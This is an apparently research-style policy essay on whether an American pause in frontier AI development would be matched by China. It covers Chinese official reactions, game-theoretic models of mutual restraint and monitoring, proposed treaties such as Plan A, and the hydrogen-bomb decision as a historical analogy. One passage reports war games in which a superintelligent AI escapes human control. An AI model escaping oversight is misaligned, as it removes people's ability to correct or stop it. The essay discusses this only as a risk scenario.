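Beijing's modest aims may also reflect a shortage of chips. In that case they could change when the shortage ended.

Chinese executives do complain about the shortage of compute. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported in January that leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up, partly because of export controls. One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around its lack of compute through hardware, open models and data.

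Chan told the House committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if competition with China came down to compute and a race to AGI. A country at that disadvantage would do well to compete on price and applications even if it secretly wanted superintelligence above all. China's present behaviour is to be expected whether or not it has that goal, so it is weak evidence either way.

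Anthropic favours the view that a lack of chips is holding China back. Its policy paper on the year 2028 describes a future in which America loosens its chip controls and an authoritarian triumph follows "on the back of American compute". Chhabra told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to prevent that. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, but those companies' own executives describe the effect of the controls in the same way. Neither Anthropic nor the executives have shown how Beijing's goals would change if it had more chips.

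Beijing's attitude may already be changing. According to Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Chinese authorities have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss restricting foreign access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would make more sense if Beijing had begun to regard its best models as strategic assets than if it wanted only to spread cheap AI around the world. They would also make it harder for Americans to tell how far behind China is.

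A better test would be to see what Chinese companies do when they get more compute. If they use most of it to serve customers, their preference for applications is probably sincere. If they use it for much larger training runs, the shortage was probably holding them back. Sales of the H200 could provide that test, but the United States would risk helping Chinese companies train larger models.

The shortage reading gives opponents of restraint only limited support, because an American pause on training wouldn't supply the chips that, on that reading, would change Beijing's aims. A pause would, however, bring first place within China's reach, and Beijing might then pool the compute that several companies now hold in one large project. That is speculation, but it is the most plausible way for American restraint to provoke a sprint, and American policymakers would have reason to watch for it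 during any long pause.

### Chinese safety rules and diplomacy

Chinese officials talk about the risk of losing control of AI. On 15 September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the American calls for a slowdown. Guo said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The day before, Chinese authorities had released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends ways to reduce them. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

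Beijing also has a way to slow its companies if it wants to. Developers must pass a government review before they release a model, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. But the review covers content as well as safety, and it doesn't cover changes developers make after release. Industry observers told Hajdari that many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. A review before release also doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model for its own research, the practice Amodei most wants to slow.

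China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and has supported a UN resolution on the subject. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. When President Xi Jinping presented the organisation, he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity". He promised to spread AI faster and offered nothing that would slow its development.

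An article from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that some AI risks cross borders whatever governments do, and that safety therefore belongs in high-level talks with the United States. The two governments have since taken a small step in that direction by agreeing at their September summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduling a dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

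These are reasons to think Beijing might listen to a proposal, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow down without one. In late July, Hajdari found that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down, although employees of the American companies had just published their letter on pacing.

### How Beijing received Amodei's plan

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed American restraint, which gave Beijing something concrete to respond to. He combined the proposal with chip controls and other measures against China, which he wrote would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

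The state-run newspaper Global Times answered the next day with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper said the essay's true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). On 14 September Guo gave the official reply, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

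Stan also reported that the commerce ministry replied to Amodei. But ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that only the foreign ministry answered him, and that the commerce ministry was rejecting a separate warning about distillation, which American security agencies had issued a few days before the essay.

Chinese experts focused on the combination of pacing and chip controls. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. If Washington wants China's help with safety but also denies it compute, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis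 asked in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Their complaint has some merit, because China would never catch up if Amodei's plan worked. Even a Chinese official who was very afraid of AI could refuse to cooperate on those terms, so the refusal doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to the danger.

It also doesn't show that Beijing would have welcomed a gentler plan. The employees' letter in July proposed nothing against China, and Beijing did not slow down in response, but this is a poor comparison because no American company had slowed down. Without a case in which the United States held back without also restricting chips, nobody can say how much of the hostility was due to the chip controls. Guo's answers still fit the view that he objected to the terms, since he attacked the confrontation on Monday and talked about strengthening safeguards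 on Tuesday.

Chinese readers were also inclined to doubt Amodei's motives from the start. Zhang describes explaining his views to a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance in the AI world, who could hardly believe that anyone would favour export controls just because he thought democracies should have the most powerful technology. She writes that analysts in Beijing tend to look at balance sheets and polls instead, and to expect a coordinated plan against China. Someone who reads American statements this way will mistake a sincere offer of restraint for a commercial or strategic trick.

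### What would make restraint believable?

Patell and Guest ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) how a powerful country can convince a suspicious rival that it will hold back. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They worry that a frightened rival might start a war to stop America from acquiring that power. Slowing AI development is a separate policy, but it raises a similar problem, because the rival has to trust a promise that the United States might gain a lot by breaking.

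Private assurances are not much use, since an aggressive government would give the same ones. A convincing signal requires a sacrifice that an aggressive government would refuse to make. Patell and Guest show that many sacrifices fail this test. Suppose the United States spends a large sum now to prove its good intentions. A peaceful government would spend as much as it expected to lose in the war it hoped to avoid. An aggressive government would spend at least as much, because it would avoid the same war and could also expect to dominate its rival afterwards. The money is gone whether the government later keeps its promise or breaks it, so spending it doesn't affect that choice.

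Costs that fall only on a government that breaks its word are more promising. If domination is worth V to the government and breaking the promise costs m, it keeps the promise only when:

**m ≥ V**

A public pledge raises m by putting the country's reputation at stake. But V could be enormous if AI made domination possible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they gained from it, and a country that dominated the world would have little need for a good reputation abroad. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem: a commitment that binds a country today may not bind it once it is far stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a new government, or the same one after experiencing overwhelming power, may want different things.

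The United States could raise m further by handing over something valuable. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But it would be very hard to get Congress to approve a stake large enough to matter. AI might also make the United States rich enough to afford the loss, or powerful enough to take the chips back by force.

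The strongest commitments, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make the forbidden act impossible. They consider AI systems that always refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, and weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Such guarantees would be the hardest to reverse, but they have serious weaknesses. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would have to inspect the models it knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the compute in the United States. Inspections could reveal how to build better models. An AI that followed the limits might also help build a successor without them.

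Some weaker measures are available now. Congress could take more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes, and the president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these would be enough, though several together might be. They are more hopeful that such measures would reassure a rival that is unsure whether AI can bring domination, or whether America would want it. The measures would only have to reduce that rival's fear below the point at which it would go to war, not win its complete trust.

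By the same reasoning, the United States would struggle to convince China that it had slowed down. A halt in new releases would prove little, because American companies keep better models private. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, but American evaluators in American laboratories might not convince Beijing. A company can also end a training pause in a day. If it kept building data centres during the pause, it would restart with more compute, so a Chinese planner could reasonably see the pause as preparation to speed up development.

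A limit on data centres would be more believable than a pause. Companies would need a long time to reverse it, and foreigners could partly check it from satellite photographs, as Cottier and Bye did with Horinger. But America would also lose more of its lead in compute. Americans who fear China can accept a pause because it is short, easy to reverse and leaves the data centres alone, but those features also make it unconvincing in Beijing.

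China might not slow down even if it were completely convinced that America had paused. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first set of payoffs, proof that America had stopped would give China a reason to race. China would gain nothing by carrying on only under their revised payoffs, which count the dangers of racing. American restraint can therefore lead China to hold back only if Beijing believes that the race itself is dangerous. Guo's warnings about AI getting out of control are some evidence that it does, but he gave up nothing by making them. It would be much stronger evidence if Beijing held back a finished Chinese model for fear of losing control of it, or capped the compute that its leading laboratories could use for research.

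## Does the argument still apply if both countries hold back?

Most of the detailed plans for a long halt in AI development would bind China as well as the United States. The China argument counts against them only if Beijing would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat.

### Plans that would bind China too

PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty against training models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety. A new agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs. PauseAI also says that individual countries, especially the United States, should pause now, and the China argument does apply to that proposal. But PauseAI accepts that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long while others carry on. It has since described its demand as a pause "ultimately anchored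 in a binding international treaty".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of AI, has drafted an agreement for both countries to hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and monitor runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to keep it at a monitored site. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead. They also agree with the China argument about acting alone, since they expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

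The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" (July 2026) is a story about what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, the American president proposes joint regulation because analysts keep warning that China would exploit a unilateral slowdown, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the story. Both countries then let AI advance under a shared limit that they raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040.

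Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid using AI to rapidly accelerate AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible in case the deal collapsed. The economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, so stopping is not the only alternative to racing.

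In March 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* suggested a treaty under which countries would pause only once government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Kokotajlo would have the United States start alone, by making its companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers, and then invite China to match it. He guesses that the rule would slow progress by a quarter to a half.

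The United States could also set an expiry date for a first step of this kind, so that the restraint would lapse if China refused to follow. A three-month pause on those terms would shorten the American lead by at most three months, which is no more than the longest wait in Amodei's November plan and much less time than China would need to catch up. The China argument applies to those three months, but not to the years of mutual restraint that might follow.

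If p is the chance that China joins a deal to hold back and complies with it, the left side of the inequality comparing racing with restraint becomes (1 − p) × a × b × d × L. The right side grows, because a deal also slows the Chinese projects that could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who says "they will" in response to a mutual plan is claiming that p is close to zero. But a deal that China secretly broke could be worse than no deal, since the United States would keep waiting while China advanced.

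### Two games

How tempting it is to cheat depends on the payoffs. Gan also analyses an agreement between the two countries and gives these illustrative values, with America's payoff first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **America advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, America gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back. If China advances, America gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. America does better by advancing whatever China does, and China is in the same position, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by holding back.

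Now suppose that advancing alone is worth only 2.0, perhaps because the country that does it might lose control of what it builds:

| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| **America advances** | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. America now does best by doing whatever China does. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than 44% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, America should advance even if it is certain that China will hold back.

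People who think a moratorium is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan Trap" paper argues that the race is really a problem of trust, or an assurance game, in which each country does better by holding back if its rival does too. Once Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about decisive advantage, their payoffs lie on the border between the two games, because a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. They expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would move the payoffs towards the assurance game.

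Roussel and colleagues' formulas show what moves countries from one game to the other. Suppose two evenly matched countries have a fairly good idea of what superintelligence requires, the winner takes everything, and a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Which game they are in then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the harm to each country would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9 times, each would hold back even if the other raced.

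Someone who takes human extinction seriously will probably put the cost well above 1.6. But governments act on the cost they perceive, and both governments have to perceive a high one. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the founding of safety institutes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western countries, so we can infer little from it about Beijing. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't yet take loss of control very seriously.

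### The price of deterring a cheat

Even if the countries start in a prisoner's dilemma, they can turn it into an assurance game by monitoring each other, because a secret advance is worth less if the other side might discover it. Gan works out how much monitoring this takes and whether the two countries would pay for it.

The payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one succeeds in secretly advancing alone and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

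If America discovers a secret Chinese programme in time, it restarts its own, and both countries get the 1.0 that comes from racing. Cheating therefore gets China 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not, while holding back gets it a certain 2.5. On average, cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of making at least one within w months is:

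**1 − e^(−m × w)**

If a country has 12 months to discover a cheat, a 32% chance of doing so requires a rate of about 0.032 discoveries per month, or one every 31 months on average. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from racing, so neither would accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring at a monthly rate of m reduces the payoff by 27 × m, which limits the rate to about 0.056. At that rate, a country needs at least 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of discovering a cheat.

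They have 12 months at first, because a follower in Gan's model needs that long to overtake a leader that has stopped. But data centres keep growing during the pause, and compute in the model doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the capability gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Months China would need to overtake in secret | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
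|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9, when its value falls below the 1.0 they would get from racing. After that, they could still deter cheating but would rather race than do what deterrence requires.

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling the price prevents it from starting. If America needed two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

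How long the agreement lasts also depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, because a follower that does more of its own research catches up faster. The share is 81% in Gan's main case, but the comparison with Chinese compute suggested about half. The agreement lasts eight months if the share is 61% and two and a half months if it is 41%.

These dates matter because the main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% from an American pause of the same length. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the chance is 79%.

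In Gan's main case, the agreement lasts less than two years. If the countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other check it, cooperation becomes safer and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

Gan may have set the standard of monitoring too low. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but cheating would still go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for even at the start.

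On the other hand, the burden of monitoring may be too great. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation on the first day. Kokotajlo's team expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If so, the expense would not end the agreement. Neither estimate includes the disadvantage of letting a rival's inspectors see how a country builds its AI.

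### Hidden data centres and better algorithms

Plan A assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can, so it proposes controlling the chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip to a licensed data centre. To find existing chips, governments would look for the enormous buildings that hold most of them and trace the rest through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to sites where the other could audit how they were used. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare.

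China could still hide the remaining 1.5%. By the paper's calculations, a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station, full of smuggled chips, would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave China a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if a project that small could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects, with nearly all the world's compute, could get there in a few months. This is a good reason to think that a cheat would not win, but it is less reassuring about safety, because to beat the cheat the declared projects would have to start the race that the deal was meant to prevent.

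Better algorithms would make a small hidden project more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, 1.5% of a country's compute could do in less than four years what all of it could do when the deal began. They would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

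Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it requires companies to publish their research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A co-author replied that stopping researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points are sound, since publishing research makes declared projects easier to check but also gives a hidden project better methods.

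Astral Codex Ten accepts that chips and algorithms will eventually improve so much that nobody could verify a deal, and concludes that the two countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two. This is far longer than Gan's 18.9 months, partly because Gan assumes a cheat can use the new data centres, whereas under Plan A those would be full of inspectors.

Specialists in verification are cautiously optimistic that AI agreements can be checked. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on large training runs would be easier to verify because they take place in a small number of very large data centers.

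### Would the two governments trust the arrangement?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A on the grounds that inspectors can report a broken rule but can't make a government want to keep it. Friedman also disputes the plan's claim to work without trust, since each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the people who settle disputes, and the inspectors, who might be spies.

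Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Smuggling makes this worse. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government does not know where all the smuggled chips in China are, it cannot prove that it is complying even when it is. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

Talks between the two governments have barely begun. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a promise between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow through. It says neither mistrust nor rivalry fully explains why such efforts stall. Tsinghua CISS notes that both sides want to keep talking,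 but expects little mutual transparency soon on matters involving both AI and nuclear weapons.

A deal also needs a believable punishment. In Gan's game, America punishes cheating by restarting its own programme, which it will do only if it prefers racing to waiting. With the illustrative payoffs it does, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But when Gan uses the 80% chance of catastrophe from the simulated race, America prefers to keep waiting, so China has no reason to fear being caught. Greater fear of AI therefore makes a government want a deal more but makes its threat to race less believable. In this case, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4.

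Plan A includes a punishment other than racing. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. Each might hold a code that the other's chips need to keep working, or the data centres might be built where the other could easily attack them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had at the start, so the pause would not have made the next race faster.

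*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, replies that either country might use this power for other reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying both sides' data centres. No instrument can show that a rival is about to build a dangerous AI the way radar can show that it has launched missiles, and experts would disagree about whether the danger was real. The plan has no procedure for settling such disagreements, and in the story the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

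Kokotajlo answered that this would still be better than the present situation, and invited people to suggest a better procedure. His answer is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. But a government deciding whether to sign would have to accept a definite new weakness to avoid a danger it may not believe in.

Even a deal with good monitoring and believable punishments might never start. Gan proves that cooperation can be stable under the right conditions, but mutual racing is also stable under those conditions. If each country expects the other to race, both will. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the terms that would least improve a defector's chance of winning and most reduce the risk of catastrophe. Such terms would make racing less attractive, but neither government would learn from them what the other expects.

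A frightening accident might change those expectations. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in a good number of them the players representing the two countries agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control, when it was too late. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. A Semafor article described the plan as reading "a bit like a fairy tale".

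An offer can be worthwhile even when p is this low. A government can keep developing AI while it waits for an answer, so the China argument is not a reason to avoid proposing a deal. The argument is much stronger against a government that stops development before it has an answer and has no plan in case the offer is rejected.

### Does a larger American lead help?

Some people who want a deal also want America to get further ahead first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead to buy time to manage the risks and to increase American leverage, as well as speeding up work on verification. China has more reason to accept limits if it expects to lose without them. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that they might want a deal once they realised American compute would keep them behind.

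The critique of Plan A doubts that China would want a deal in which both countries hold back. China is only about eight months behind in AI models and already leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity. A confident rising power might not believe that it was about to lose everything, even if it was. Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine his case that China would want a deal, but argued that if China did catch up, the United States would become more interested in one.

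The same reasoning counts against widening the lead. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He also thinks export controls, the main tool for widening the lead, have probably made cooperation less likely.

In Gan's game, an American lead can also either help or hurt an agreement. A lead in compute gives America more time to respond to cheating. If China had as much compute as the United States but models six months behind, it could secretly overtake the United States in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at the monitoring cost Gan uses. But a lead that improves America's chances in an open race makes China less willing to comply, because China then gains less from sharing control. If America would win 55% of the control in such a race instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of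 18.9. At 60%, it ends before month three.

Roussel and colleagues' threshold of 1.6 applies to evenly matched countries, and their formulas give a higher one for a country that is behind. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both made the same choice, the follower holds back in return for the leader's restraint only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. The follower is unlikely to win if both are careful, so it has more to gain by cutting corners while the leader is careful.

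A larger lead is therefore most useful to an American government willing to trade some of it. Plan A includes such a trade, in which China would see how American companies train their models and America would keep its advantage in compute. Under Amodei's plan, America would widen its lead and then ask China to cooperate. Beijing would have reason to fear losing, but that plan doesn't yet give it a reason to sign an agreement.

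## What happened when earlier rivals faced the same choice?

American presidents faced the argument that "they will build it anyway" long before AI. In 1950 Harry Truman accepted it as a reason to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviets pressed ahead with their own weapons programs both times, which supports premise 2, but neither case gives much support to premise 3.

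### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The atomic bombs of 1945 released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and has no upper limit to its power. In 1949 nobody knew how to make one. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, several American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they named the "Super".

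The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort, even though it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six of the eight members present wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the pledge.

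The six also answered the objection that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb. They thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade. If the Soviets did build one and used it, they argued, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. The committee therefore accepted that premise 2 might be true but rejected premise 3.

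Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, gave Truman the opposite advice. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) numbered his premises. He wrote that the Soviets had the skill to build the bomb and that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He guessed that development took about two years, so a Soviet programme might already be well along. If the United States alone renounced the bomb, the Soviets could easily end up as the only country that had it. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise not to build it.

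In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the bomb and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. (This account is second-hand, from an official who probably heard it from Secretary of State Dean Acheson.) Truman announced publicly that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

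### What the Soviets were doing

Strauss was wrong about how far the Soviets had got. Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, recounts its history in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). Soviet scientists first became interested in the subject in 1945, after spies reported on the American work. In 1948 the government ordered research into whether such a bomb was feasible, but not its construction. By mid-1949 the scientists had drawn up plans for a larger effort, but the leadership put off a decision and acted only after Truman's announcement. A committee discussed the bomb within four days, and on 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered its development.

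The American decision may therefore have helped start the Soviet programme that Strauss thought was already under way. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes a similar reaction to material from Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Soviet leaders took the material as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own.

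Stalin might not have held back even if Truman had. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness and would have carried on. The historian David Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. Amok Dispatch quotes his history of the Soviet programme on Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". Goncharov's chronology is good evidence that American restraint would have delayed the Soviet bomb, but weak evidence that restraint would have prevented it.

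The main tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen explosion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | 0.4 megatons | Fission bomb boosted with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen device suitable for delivery by aircraft |
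| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | Megaton range | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Mike was nearly 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The American lead was three years, measured from Mike to RDS-37.

### What if the United States had waited?

In his book *The Advisors*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He gave a shorter version in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes the book's preface, which attributes an arms race that went faster than American security required to "technological exuberance."

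York assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. The United States would still have improved its fission bombs and tested a half-megaton one by November 1952, as it actually did. When the Soviets tested Joe 4 in August 1953, they would only have matched the power of the largest American bomb.

That test would have alarmed Washington into starting its own crash programme. American scientists would have started with results from small fusion experiments and faster computers than they had in 1950. York expects they would have tested a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

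In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would have kept to their actual schedule and tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, perhaps about five months before the Americans. York thought this lead would not have mattered, because a country needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and America had the greater production capacity. He thought it most probable that the Soviets would not have succeeded until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans, because without the American Mike test they would not have known that a much better design than their own Joe 4 existed.

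Goncharov's account supports York on that last point. In January 1954 Soviet physicists sketched a bomb in which one explosion would compress the fuel for another. They had not realised that radiation from the first explosion could do this, and they doubted the scheme would work. News of Bravo convinced them that an effective method existed and that it must have two stages. They found it that March and April. Seventy years later, OpenAI's o1 helped its competitors in much the same way, by showing that an approach worked without explaining it.

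But the Soviets had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, so they might have found one sooner than York supposed. His dates of 1957 and 1958 rest on his judgement of how long that discovery would have taken, which nobody can calculate.

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suggest that the American tests revealed something about the bomb's design as well as the fact that it worked. Fallout from the 1952 Mike test contained heavy elements that could form only in highly compressed fuel, so a skilled laboratory could have learned from it that the design depended on compression. The physicist Hans Bethe told them that this was probably how the Soviets were led to the right design, but that he could not prove it. If the Soviets learned this in 1952, however, it is hard to see why they took until 1954 to work out the design. Bethe had better evidence about the British, who told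 him that they got the idea from fallout from the Soviet test of 1955.

### Objections to York

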